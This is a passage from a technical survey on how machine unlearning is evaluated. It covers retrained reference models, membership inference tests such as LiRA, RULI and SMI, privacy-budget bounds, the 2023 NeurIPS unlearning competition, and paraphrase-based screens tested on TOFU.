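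The likely cause is that many unlearning methods train on particular phrasings and mainly change how the model responds to those. A check that used paraphrases rejected 77–87% of the candidates from these methods because they still held the facts. The problem was that the auditor had compared the candidates with the reference on the same sentences that the unlearning had targeted. The reference was not at fault, since it had never seen the facts in any wording.

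This is one preprint on small models, with only four forgotten facts per cell, and facts in real documents are less isolated than invented ones. But it agrees with a result on multimodal models, which can approach the retrained model's accuracy while becoming less like it internally. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found that, of 170 models that still worked properly after unlearning, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain questions, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations.

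Questions are also useless if the original model and the reference already agree on them, because a procedure that does nothing would pass. Polat and colleagues prove that, for a class of well-behaved models, deleting one of n records can change a prediction by at most a constant divided by n. With tens of thousands of records, the original may therefore already be very close to the reference. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models to study whether an evaluator can miss a real deletion. In one of its comparisons, the original and retrained models could barely be told apart.

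An auditor can check whether a test can detect the deleted data's influence by running it on the original model. If the original model passes, the test cannot detect that influence. Polat and colleagues also recommend reporting how much retraining changed the prediction, alongside the error that remained. A model may predict a deleted record well after retraining even if it depended on that record considerably before. When the researchers fitted the crystal data in two ways, the fit with the lower deletion floor also showed the larger change on more than half of the records.

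### Telling two models apart

With enough well-chosen questions, the comparison may become too strict. Brimhall and colleagues describe an extreme case, a game in which an adversary tries to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The adversary knows the training and unlearning algorithms, chooses the training data, receives the original model, and then chooses the forget set. An unlearning method succeeds only if no adversary with realistic computing power can do more than negligibly better than guessing.

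Brimhall and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a standard image network. The most revealing is the one with a formal guarantee, which adds random noise to the weights. They varied the noise over a factor of 10,000, and with a forget set of 1,000 images the adversary told the unlearned model from the retrained one every time. The two models should become hard to tell apart only somewhere between two of the tested noise levels, because there the noise would happen to move the model about as far from the original as retraining does.

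If an unlearning method uses no randomness, the adversary can identify the unlearned model without a statistical test. It has the original model and the unlearning algorithm, so it can run the algorithm itself and check which of the two models has exactly the same weights as the result. This fails only if the random retraining happens to produce the same model. If retraining produces any given model at most 1% of the time, the adversary wins at least 99% of the games. For a neural network, the chance of such a coincidence is far smaller than 1%.

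This does not show that the forgotten data remained, because the argument does not depend on what information the model contains. A provider could discard the original model and retrain on the retain set, always with the same published seed and on hardware that repeats calculations exactly. No information from the forget set could enter the new model's weights, yet the adversary could still repeat the retraining, recognise the result, and win. Brimhall and colleagues are right that a method which survives their game has left no usable trace of the forget set, but a loss does not show that a trace remains. They treat a loss as a failure to unlearn only because their definition requires the two models to be indistinguishable.

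The experimental results are ambiguous for a similar reason. On the forget set, the unlearned models' predictions usually stayed much closer to the original's than the retrained models' did. Some of that closeness may be leftover influence of the forgotten images. But an unlearned model also starts from the original's weights, while a retrained one starts from new random weights, and two separately trained networks differ even when they have seen the same data. Applying the unlearning procedure to a model that had never seen the forget set could separate these explanations. If the adversary could pick out that model just as easily, the detectable differences would be coming from the procedure rather than from the forgotten images.

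Unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise language models that had unlearned the hazardous material in WMDP. The classifiers were nearly perfect when given the activations just before the output, and less accurate when given only the text. They compared unlearned models with the originals, so the results don't measure how close the unlearned models were to retrained ones. An observer may therefore be able to tell that someone has altered a model without learning what information it still holds.

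Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result, usually by adding noise. It can meet the strict standard when an adversary sees only outputs, but Brimhall and colleagues show that the noise needed would leave the model no more useful than an untrained one. For most purposes, a standard with a stated ε seems better, because the auditor can then report how different the models are, not only whether anyone can tell them apart.

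### Predicting the reference instead of training it

Since the reference is so expensive, Georgiev and colleagues tried to predict its outputs. They used data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's answers. For an input x, such as a photograph, they give every training example i a coefficient βᵢ(x), the amount that including the example adds to the model's output on x. The predicted output after deletion is then

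predicted output = original output − sum of βᵢ(x) over the forget set

Suppose a classifier's margin on a photograph, meaning how strongly it favours the right label, is 5.0. The forget set contains that photograph, with a coefficient of 1.2, and two similar ones, with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting all three coefficients gives a predicted margin of 3.1 without the forget set. Subtracting only the photograph's own coefficient gives 3.8. For forget sets of related images, ignoring similar photographs in this way made the predictions clearly worse.

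To estimate the coefficients, the researchers trained many models on random parts of the data and fitted a regression to their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the predicted outputs were close to those of real retrained models for almost all images. Fine-tuning the original model to match the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as matching those of a real retrained model.

The estimates needed between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models, though each additional model improved the unlearning less. Training this many models to avoid training one reference saves computation only if a provider can reuse them for many deletion requests. If each request would otherwise need 100 references, ten requests would need as many models as the 1,000 trained for the estimates. A faster approximation called TRAK took about a thousandth of the computing time and gave worse results, but still better ones than earlier unlearning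 methods.

The prediction adds its own error to the noise of retraining. It assumes that the effects of training examples add up, but reducing all the coefficients by about a tenth made it slightly more accurate, so the plain sum seems to overstate the effect of deletion. With that reduction, the predicted margin in the example would be 3.29 instead of 3.1. The prediction also starts from one original model's output, so anything unusual about that model carries over. An auditor who found a candidate with a margin of 3.3 could not tell whether it had failed to forget or the prediction was a little low. To learn how large the errors usually are, the auditor would have to retrain some real references for trial forget sets.

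If the provider unlearns by training the model to match these same predictions, the model will score well against them even where they are wrong, so an auditor would need separate estimates or a real reference model. Georgiev and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers with few classes. They expect it to require heavy computation for language models, where every possible next token is in effect another class.

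## Statistical tests for traces of the forgotten examples

An auditor can compare an unlearned model with a reference model, whether trained or predicted, but still needs a rule for deciding whether a difference is a trace of the forget set. The rule usually comes from membership inference. If a membership inference attack still identifies examples in the forget set as training data, the model has probably not forgotten them.

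### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. The simplest membership inference attack therefore computes the model's loss (a measure of its error) on an example and predicts that the example was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, describe membership inference in general as computing a score and comparing it with a cutoff.

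A single cutoff works badly because some examples are easier than others. In the disease model, a patient with textbook symptoms may have a low loss even if the model was never trained on her record, so the attack would wrongly label it as training data. The attack may also miss a record that was in the training data, because a rare combination of illnesses can keep its loss high.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, judges each example against its own history. The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, called shadow models, some with the example in their training data and some without. Each one gives the right answer some probability p, which the attacker converts to a score s = ln(p/(1 − p)). This conversion makes the scores look more like a normal distribution. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from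 models trained without it, and then computes

likelihood ratio = (height of the "with" curve at s) / (height of the "without" curve at s)

Suppose the "with" scores average 4, the "without" scores average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the right answer a probability of 97%, its score is about 3.5. That score is 2.6 times as likely under the "with" curve, so the attacker leans towards "member". For an easy example, the two curves would nearly coincide, and the ratio would stay close to 1 whatever probability the model gave the right answer.

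In a test of unlearning, the model under test has trained on the example and the provider has then tried to remove it, so the "with" shadow models should go through the same unlearning procedure. Hayes and co-authors adapted LiRA to unlearning in 2024, in an attack called U-LiRA. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that existing unlearning algorithms were more vulnerable to U-LiRA than to earlier attacks.

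### Why a raw attack score misleads

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that ranking unlearning methods by how badly an attack does against them may not put retraining first, although no method can remove data more completely. An attack's mistakes depend on the attack and on the examples it is used on. Suppose the forget set consists mostly of typical examples, and an attack classifies 60% of them as members of the training set even in a retrained model. A provider who overshoots and lowers that rate to 45% would rank above retraining.

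Tu and colleagues avoid this by turning the evaluation into a game. They split a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set of the same size as the forget set. The defender trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forget set" when the examples come from the forget set and how often it does so when they come from the test set, averaged over all possible splits.

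An example with two photographs shows how the averaging corrects the attack's bias. The attack always classifies photograph 1 as a member because it is easy, and classifies photograph 2 as a member only if training left a trace of it. For a model retrained without either photograph, the attack scores 1 − 0 = 1 when photograph 1 is the forget set and photograph 2 is the test set, and 0 − 1 = −1 when they are swapped. The average is 0, as it should be. If unlearning leaves a trace of whichever photograph it was supposed to remove, the scores are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, and the average is 0.5.

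The same cancellation works for any attack, so the advantage for a retrained model is always exactly 0. Tu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for certified unlearning methods. Running every split would take far too much computation, so they approximate the average with the SWAP test. The result reflects how an unlearning procedure treats randomly chosen examples, and the procedure may have treated the particular record that a participant withdrew differently.

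### Looking for the most exposed examples

An average result across forgotten examples can hide one that is badly protected. Models memorise some examples far more than others, and Naderloui and colleagues argue that evaluations using randomly chosen forgotten examples test mostly safe ones. In their framework, RULI, the adversary chooses mainly vulnerable examples to target.

RULI also separates two questions that earlier attacks treated as one. Its privacy attack tests whether an example was unlearned or was never in the training data, which corresponds to the membership claim. This attack uses only the unlearned model and shadow models. Its efficacy attack tests whether an answer came from an unlearned or a retrained model, which corresponds to the counterfactual claim. This attack needs an evaluator who can train the models for comparison.

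RULI detected at least 20% of the targeted examples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) after unlearning by a method based on gradient ascent, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It detected up to 54% of the seven-token sequences that a small language model was supposed to have unlearned. Attacks based only on averages consistently found less leakage. The targets were unusually vulnerable, so these rates do not estimate the risk to a typical participant, but people with unusual records may also ask for deletion.

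### Whether a forgotten example should look like a new one

Sun and colleagues object to the whole approach. An ordinary attack learns to separate members from non-members, and the auditor then applies it to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. If the attack doesn't recognise an example as a member, the auditor records it as forgotten, but the attack may have failed because it had not learned to classify such examples. They prove an upper bound on the attack's error that includes a term that grows as the unlearned examples become less like the attack's training data.

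The objection is sound for attacks that learn only from ordinary members and non-members. It is weaker against U-LiRA and RULI, whose shadow models also go through unlearning, although Sun and colleagues think that such changes do not remove the bias. They say that unlearning pushes examples in the opposite direction from training. That describes gradient ascent but not retraining, after which a forgotten example is a non-member.

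Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), still measures resemblance to non-members. It takes the network's internal features for members, non-members and unlearned examples, and finds the mixture of the first two groups that best matches the third:

features of unlearned examples ≈ (1 − ρ) · features of members + ρ · features of non-members

The score ρ is the estimated share forgotten. SMI needs no shadow models, so an audit took about 1 to 4 seconds, compared with 41 minutes to train a single shadow model. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and its estimates stabilized only with about 200 forgotten examples, so auditors cannot use it to check one person's deletion.

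SMI also has a calibration problem. Fully retrained models should score 100%, but the two versions of SMI gave them about 80–94%, depending on the dataset and network. A score of 85% is therefore hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. The ranking was still sensible in these tests. The version that gave retrained models 90–94% gave SCRUB 62–78% and simple fine-tuning on the retain set 55–69%.

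### From a detection rate to a bound on epsilon

An auditor can also avoid calibrating the score itself, by converting the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε, as in the earlier example with rates of 50% and 5%. Let TPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule flags as "unlearned" (true positives), and FPR the share of retrained models that it flags by mistake (false positives). If δ is 0, certified unlearning requires TPR to be at most e^ε · FPR, so

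ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR)

If the detection rate (TPR) is 30% and the false-alarm rate (FPR) is 1%, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A provider who promised an ε of 1 has broken that promise, because an ε of 1 allows at most 2.7% detection at the same false-alarm rate. The unflagged models give a second lower bound, ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)), which is 0.35. The auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

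A rule that raises few false alarms can reveal much more than its overall accuracy suggests. If half the models are unlearned and half retrained, the rule above is right 64.5% of the time. A rule with 65% detection and 35% false alarms is right 65% of the time, but its bound is only 0.62. RULI therefore reports detection rates at a fixed, low false-alarm rate.

The formula requires the true error rates, however, and the auditor has only estimates.

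### The competition metric of 2023

A competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference used such estimates to rank unlearning algorithms. Its organisers describe the method in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The 1,121 teams had to make an age-prediction model forget some of the people whose photographs it was trained on. Their algorithms could take at most about a fifth of the time that retraining would.

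For each forgotten photograph, the organisers collected scores from 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They tried many thresholds for separating the two groups, including pairs of thresholds that singled out a middle range of scores. They computed ε from the error rates of each and kept the largest value. Each additional 0.5 of ε halved a photograph's points, so a photograph with an ε of 1.2 got a quarter as many points as one with an ε of 0.2. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set and reduced the average if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on the retain or test data.

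Several algorithms had almost the same gap in forget-set accuracy from a retrained model, but very different forgetting scores. The algorithm with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights and lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

The ε values are useful for ranking algorithms, but they are not proven bounds. They are calculated as if the observed error rates were exact, so a threshold that happened to separate all the models perfectly would give an infinite ε. Choosing the best threshold on the same models used to measure its errors also tends to raise ε. Triantafillou and colleagues tried variations to check for such effects, and the ranking of the leading algorithms stayed the same.

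To save computation, the competition produced all 512 unlearned models from a single original model. This underestimated one algorithm that used little randomness, because its outputs depended heavily on that starting model. The most rigorous later version used 1,024 fresh original models and 1,024 fresh retrained models in each of 20 repetitions, for a total of 20,480 of each. The organisers acknowledge that using this much computation for evaluation defeats the purpose of avoiding retraining, unless one evaluation can cover many later uses of the algorithm.

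Researchers still use the metric. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) included it among their measures in *When unlearning is free*, which argues that providers can skip forgotten examples that have almost no influence on the model. Skipping them cut computing time by up to about half.

### Why a few perfect runs prove nothing

An auditor who wants to refute a provider's claim has to allow for luck. The usual tool is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true error rates that are compatible with the errors observed. Suppose the auditor tests five unlearned and five retrained models and classifies all ten correctly. The observed error rates are both 0, but the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is

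1 − 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.52

The auditor must therefore allow for the possibility that the rule misses 52% of unlearned models and raises false alarms on 52% of retrained ones. The bound on ε is then ln(0.48/0.52), which is slightly negative. Since ε cannot be negative, the auditor reports 0. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also report a bound of zero from ten error-free runs in a similar test.

To prove an ε of 3.4 in this way, the auditor would need to test about 113 models of each kind without an error. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues simulated 200,000 test models by drawing them from fitted distributions instead of training each one, and even with that many, the bound could not exceed about 10.2.

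### An auditor that makes many guesses in each run

Sarmasarkar and colleagues get more out of each run by asking many questions about the same model. Their auditor sets aside a pool of training examples and divides it into m groups. In each run, it does the following:

- It picks half of the groups at random, trains a model on them together with the retain set, and has the unlearning procedure remove them again. The other half never enters training.
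- It examines the unlearned model and guesses which groups were in the training data. It marks r/2 groups as "used" and r/2 as "never used", and abstains on the rest.
- It counts the correct guesses. This is the overlap score, which would average r/2 by pure chance.

The auditor makes the guesses with a version of LiRA. In separate calibration runs, it records each example's scores from models that unlearned it and from models that never saw it, and fits a normal curve to each set of scores. It then marks the groups with the highest likelihood ratios as "used" and those with the lowest as "never used". A bad fit would make the guesses less accurate, but the bound would still be valid.

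The conversion to ε rests on a simple idea. If unlearning works, the model should be close to one trained on the retain set alone, whichever half of the pool the auditor picked. Each of two unlearned models is within ε of that reference, so they are within 2ε of each other. Let M be the number of ways to pick half of the groups. If δ is 0, the chance of classifying every group correctly in one run is at most

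e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

With six groups there are 20 ways to pick three, so the chance of picking the right three is 1 in 20 at an ε of 0. Ten perfect runs in a row would have a probability below 5% unless 2ε were at least 4.0, so ε must be at least 2.0. This is a useful bound from ten runs, which was too few to prove anything with one question per run. With 100 groups, ten perfect runs would give a lower bound on ε of about 34. (The paper prints 4.00 and 67.87 for these two cases, apparently before halving.) For imperfect guesses, the auditor counts how many of the possible halves would give each overlap score and bounds the average score over all runs.

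Abstaining helps because the auditor doesn't have to guess about groups it can't classify. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, treating each of 4,500 images as its own group, the bound was 30 when the auditor guessed on 200 images, 90 on 2,000, and 67 on 4,000. More guesses strengthened the evidence only until the auditor had to include images on which its guesses were nearly random.

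### Results on photographs and plays

The researchers tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and a small language model that predicts text from Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. On CIFAR-100, the pool held a tenth of the training images, chosen either at random or from largely separate classes. On Shakespeare, the pool held the lines of 33 of the 300 roles. The table gives the lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence. Where a method has a range, the researchers tried several settings.

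| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Ascent alternating with ordinary training | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

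The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the error to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, and then adds noise. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say that its guarantee assumes a convex error function, which has no separate valleys where training could end up. Neural networks don't have convex error functions, and on random images the method gave the highest bound of all. Adding ten times as much noise reduced the bound to 0.2 but also lowered test accuracy from 51% to 19%.

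By a rough calculation from the paper's formula, an ε of 142.5 corresponds to picking out the forgotten images correctly in only about 70% of 3,000 guesses. The bound is so large because it covers the whole forget set of 2,250 images, and thousands of small traces add up to overwhelming evidence that something remains. It does not measure how exposed any one participant's record is.

Accuracy predicted these results poorly. When gradient ascent was used to remove images from separate classes, accuracy on them fell to 2.5%, but the bound was 86. On Shakespeare, accuracy was about the same in nearly every setting, while the bounds ranged from 0.17 to 16.1. Gradient ascent also shows that a good result on one dataset does little to predict the result on another.

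The bounds strictly apply only if δ is 0, but guarantees for methods that add normally distributed noise allow a small positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend their theorem to that case, but with thousands of groups the extended bound becomes useless even at a δ of one in ten billion. A provider could object that the audit has not formally refuted a guarantee with a positive δ. This looks more like a weakness of the proof than of the evidence, because δ allows for rare failures, whereas the auditor guessed well on average over ten runs.

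### A bound of zero

Model clipping repeatedly limits the size of the weights and adds noise, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited it at settings with a certified ε as high as 100,000, and the audit's lower bound on ε was about 0. A certified ε that large gives no useful guarantee, so either the method forgets far better than its proof shows, or the audit missed traces that remained.

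The audit could not have distinguished these possibilities. The noise hid the traces of single images, so the researchers used only six groups of 750 images and 100 runs. Even if every guess had been right, the formula would have given an ε of no more than about 3.2. Every result the audit could have produced, including the bound of 0, was therefore compatible with the claim of 100,000.

The auditor's settings also affected the bound for methods that clearly left traces. For gradient ascent on CIFAR-100, the bound was 90 with single images but never above 1.3 with groups of 500. An auditor who had tried only the large groups would have missed nearly all the evidence. The researchers also tested simple models they could analyse mathematically. For a linear regression with noise certified at an ε of 10, the best bound was 2.5.

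A bound larger than the claimed ε therefore disproves the claim, but a bound near zero only means that this attack, with these settings and this number of runs, did not disprove it. The other certified method in the study, rewind-to-delete, also had low bounds on CIFAR-100, but its guarantee required a form of training that left the original model only about 4% accurate.

### The cost of rerunning training

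Each audit run requires training a new model and then unlearning part of its data. For the methods without a guarantee, the auditor used 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs for each setting. A run with a small network took 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor, so auditing one setting took 45 to 60 hours. Auditing model clipping takes 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible halves, or 1,000 runs before the test begins.

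The auditor must also be able to choose the training data, know the initial weights and the batch order, and run the provider's unlearning procedure at will. A developer can do this in a laboratory, but could hardly afford it for a large language model. A regulator who has only API access to one finished model can't do it at all.

A provider might audit the procedure on a small model and apply the result to the large one. Tu and colleagues report that their SWAP test was robust to changes in dataset size, and they recommend such small-scale experiments. But the bound for gradient ascent was about 80 on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on Shakespeare, so a provider would need evidence that the result holds for its own data and model.

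## Testing without a retrained model

An auditor who can't rerun the training can still test the model on facts that it certainly never learned. A model that has forgotten a fact should assign it about the same probability as a similar fact it was never taught. Yang and Yeung built a test on this idea and tried it on the small language models and made-up facts from their work on retraining noise. They already had retrained reference models for these, so they could also measure how often the test is wrong.

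### The paraphrase screen

The test is a screen, so it can be used to reject a model but not to approve one. It compares the facts the model was meant to forget with controls, which are invented facts of the same kind that were never in any model's training data. The tester words every fact in ways that neither the training nor the unlearning used, then measures the model's loss, in nats, on the right answer. A lower loss means the model gives that answer a higher probability.

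Some answers are easier to guess than others whatever a model has learned. The tester therefore subtracts the loss of the base model, the version from before training on the facts:

shift = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model

Suppose the base model's loss is 9.0 on a forgotten fact and 10.0 on a control, and the unlearned model's losses are 6.0 and 9.6. The shifts are −3.0 and −0.4, so the unlearned model predicts the forgotten fact much better than the base model did, but the control only slightly better. The tester ranks all the facts together by their shifts. If the forgotten facts cluster at the bottom of the ranking, the model still retains them and fails the screen.

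Careless unlearning can raise a model's loss on everything, which might look like forgetting. The screen accounts for this by testing the unlearned model on both groups of questions, so general damage also raises the shifts on the control questions.

Subtracting the original model's loss instead would make the comparison misleading. The original model knows the forgotten fact, so its loss might be 1.0 on that fact but about 10 on the control. The unlearned model in the example would then have a shift of +5.0 on the forgotten fact and −0.4 on the control. It would seem to have forgotten more than enough, although its loss on the fact is still 3 nats below the base model's.

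The screen therefore suits a provider who fine-tuned a public model on data such as customers' letters, because the public model can serve as the base. If the facts were in the data from the start of training, there is no earlier version that had learned everything except those facts. The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, which some APIs do not return.

### How many controls the ranking needs

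The screen's p-value is the probability of a ranking at least this lopsided if the forgotten facts were no more familiar than the controls. With four forgotten facts and four controls, the forgotten facts can take four of the eight places in 70 ways, all equally likely if the groups do not differ. In the worst result for the model, the forgotten facts take the four lowest places, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

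A p-value of 1/70 is low enough to reject a single model at the usual 5% level. But Yang and Yeung had up to 20 unlearned models, or candidates, in each test case. If all 20 had forgotten the data, testing each at the 5% level would wrongly reject one of them on average. They therefore used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of candidates, and moves on to the next smallest only if it rejects that one. With 20 candidates, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0025 or less. Since the test cannot produce a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014, the screen cannot reject any of the 20, even if they all recite the facts they were supposed to forget word for word.

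In general, with m forgotten facts, n controls, K candidates and a significance level of α, a rejection is possible only if

(number of ways to choose m places out of m + n) ≥ K/α

For 20 candidates at the 5% level, K/α is 400. Sixteen controls give 4,845 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.0002. When Yang and Yeung tested the same 820 candidates with 16 controls instead of 4, the number rejected rose from 0 to 498. Someone who had used only 4 controls could have reported that all 820 passed.

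Controls are easy to add because the tester only has to run them through existing models. Eight controls would have been enough here. Adding forgotten facts is harder because it changes what the models learn. For a deletion request about a single fact, the condition requires at least 19 controls to reject one model, and at least 399 to reject any of 20.

Meeting the condition makes a rejection possible, but not necessarily likely. Suppose a model still holds three of the four facts and has forgotten the fourth, which ranks in the middle of the 16 controls. The p-value is then 53/4,845, or about 0.011, so the screen would reject this model if the auditor tested it alone. In a pool of 20, Holm's correction would reject it only after rejecting 16 others. A model that still holds just one of the four facts would probably pass even if tested alone, so the screen offers little protection to someone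 whose record is the only one in the forget set that the model still holds.

### Passing the screen and having forgotten

The screen left 322 candidates unrejected. It had failed to show that they still held the facts, but that doesn't show they had forgotten them. To support the conclusion that they had, a tester needs an equivalence test. This test assumes that the two groups of facts differ by more than some tolerance, and the data must rule out a difference that large in either direction.

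Yang and Yeung ran such a test on the 322 survivors with a tolerance of 0.93 nats, their figure for the typical noise between retrained models. Only 28.0% of the survivors (confidence interval 22.6% to 34.0%), or about 90 of the original 820 candidates, were equivalent to never having learned the facts. The median gap between forgotten facts and controls was 1.93 nats, about twice the tolerance.

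The other 72% had not necessarily kept the facts. A gap in either direction counts, so some of these models had probably gone too far in removing the facts. For others, four forgotten facts may have been too few to give a clear result.

### The round trip

A model can pass the screen because unlearning badly damaged it. Yang and Yeung therefore add a test of collateral damage, in which they delete the facts, teach them again and compare the result with the original model. If unlearning removed only the forgotten facts, relearning them should restore the original model. If it also harmed other knowledge, that harm should remain. They measure the remaining difference, called the round-trip residual, on the retained facts and on ordinary Wikipedia text. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more.

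The screen first used fixed limits, under which the residual and the loss on the retained facts each had to be at most 0.5. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed.

Yang and Yeung also put the retrained reference through the same checks. It passed the screen in 43 of the 45 test cases, the limit on retained facts in 11 and the round trip in 7. It passed all three in just one case. Since the reference never saw the forgotten facts and is the standard for success, the limits must be at fault, and failing these checks doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed.

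The original model's results explain what went wrong. Nobody had removed anything from it, yet its loss on the retained facts had a median of 1.20 nats and was within the limit in only 4 cases, because these models had never learned the invented facts that well. When Yang and Yeung trained the original model again on facts it already knew, in 31 cases it ended up more than 0.5 away from where it had started. Most of this drift came from the extra training. After 15 steps, three of the five model families were still within the limit (GPT-2 had moved only 0.05), and the drift grew with more steps. OLMo was always at least 1.4 away.

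Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with their tolerances for retraining noise, and subtracted the original model's own drift from the residual. The 38 candidates that passed came from 15 of the 45 cases. In the other 30, the procedure reported "uncertified" instead of choosing a candidate. The best candidate in each of the 15 cases was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on paraphrases of the forgotten facts. In the same cases, the candidates that best matched the reference on the training phrasings were 5.17 nats from it on those paraphrases. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this comparison favours the new rule, because the rule selects for closeness on paraphrases.

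Abstaining is sensible when the evidence is too weak, and a pass is more informative if the tester could have abstained. But the repaired limits require a retrained reference in every test case, and several more retrainings to measure the noise. An auditor without these has only the screen and the raw residual, and would have to use tolerances from smaller models, which may not suit the larger one.

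### Which facts can be tested this way

The screen also assumes that the forgotten facts would be as unfamiliar to a retrained model as the controls are. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about what happens when this is false and a tester must choose one of several candidates without seeing the retrained model. The tester observes X, which consists of each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts, each candidate's round-trip residual, and the distribution of the original model's losses on never-learned facts. The tester doesn't know τ, the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts. A candidate is adequate if its loss on those facts is at least τ and it is within a set distance of the retrained model.

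The theorem states that a rule which always picks an adequate candidate from X alone exists if and only if X determines τ. It needs two assumptions:

- **Residual soundness:** some candidates have a loss of at least τ, and the one among them with the smallest round-trip residual is close enough to the retrained model.
- **Threshold separation:** if two situations give the same X but different values of τ, no candidate is adequate in both.

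The proof has two cases. If X determines τ, the tester can discard every candidate with a loss below τ and take the remaining one with the smallest residual, which is adequate by residual soundness. If X does not determine τ, there are two situations with the same X but different values of τ. Any rule based only on X picks the same candidate in both, and by threshold separation that candidate is inadequate in at least one.

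Yang and Yeung admit that both assumptions are strong. Without threshold separation, the "only if" half can fail. If the two values of τ were nearly the same, one candidate might be close enough to both retrained models, and the tester could pick it without knowing which situation was real. Residual soundness is hard to rely on when so much of the residual comes from extra training.

X does determine τ if the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts can be inferred from the losses on never-learned facts, for instance because the averages are equal. Yang and Yeung call this counterfactual exchangeability. (Their formula also equates τ with a figure from the original model's losses on the forgotten facts, which looks like a slip because the original model had learned them.) The condition is plausible for invented facts unrelated to anything else in the training data.

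The screen fails for the councillor whose debts appear in three retained articles. A retrained model would learn about the debts from those articles, so its loss on them might be 1 nat, compared with 8 for the debts of an invented councillor. The screen would therefore wrongly fail an unlearned model that matched the retrained one exactly. The tester can't tell from the losses alone whether a model learned about the debts from the deleted article or from the retained ones.

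A tester can check in advance whether a fact can be inferred from the retained text. The tester puts the related retained text into the base model's prompt, asks for the fact, and subtracts the original model's loss from the base model's. A difference near zero means that the base model can work out the answer from that text. Yang and Yeung tried this on facts they had made inferable to five different degrees. The estimates put the five settings in nearly the same order as results from real retrained models (a rank correlation of 0.97), with an average error of 1.7 nats. The method identifies facts for which the screen is unsuitable, if the tester knows which retained text to put in the prompt, but it did not predict how well the selection would work on other facts.

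### TOFU, where every candidate fails

The screen doesn't work on *TOFU*, the best-known benchmark for unlearning in language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have been trained on them before fine-tuning.

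Yang and Yeung ran their screen on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, with 40 forgotten questions and 40 controls, far more than the sample-size condition requires. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. The published retrained model had never seen the forgotten authors, yet its loss on them was about 0.5 to 2 nats, while the loss on the controls was about 8. To reach the level of the controls, a candidate would have had to become far worse than the retrained model. Yang and Yeung conclude that a model can infer much of TOFU from the style of the retained authors, and that the right verdict is "uncertified".

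Other evidence supports the claim that knowledge carries over between TOFU's fictional authors. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although all those authors share with the ones in training is that GPT-4 generated them. Some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

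TOFU answers are also easy to get partly right. GPT-4 was told to put the author's full name in each question and to write self-contained answers, so the answers are likely to repeat words from the questions. Before any training on TOFU, Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on ROUGE, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.36. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that some questions need only a yes or no, which a model can easily guess.

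But this doesn't fully explain the result. A retrained model has been trained on neither the forgotten authors nor any new authors GPT-4 might invent from the same instructions. It should predict both groups equally well, because whatever it has learned about the style applies to both. A gap of 6 nats or more suggests that the controls, which Yang and Yeung describe as novel questions and answers, were not written in TOFU's style.

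Better controls exist for TOFU. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) generated new sets of fictitious authors for membership tests, using TOFU's original prompts and the same version of GPT-4. The screen might well work on TOFU with these sets as controls. New controls would not help in the councillor's case, where particular retained articles reveal a particular fact.

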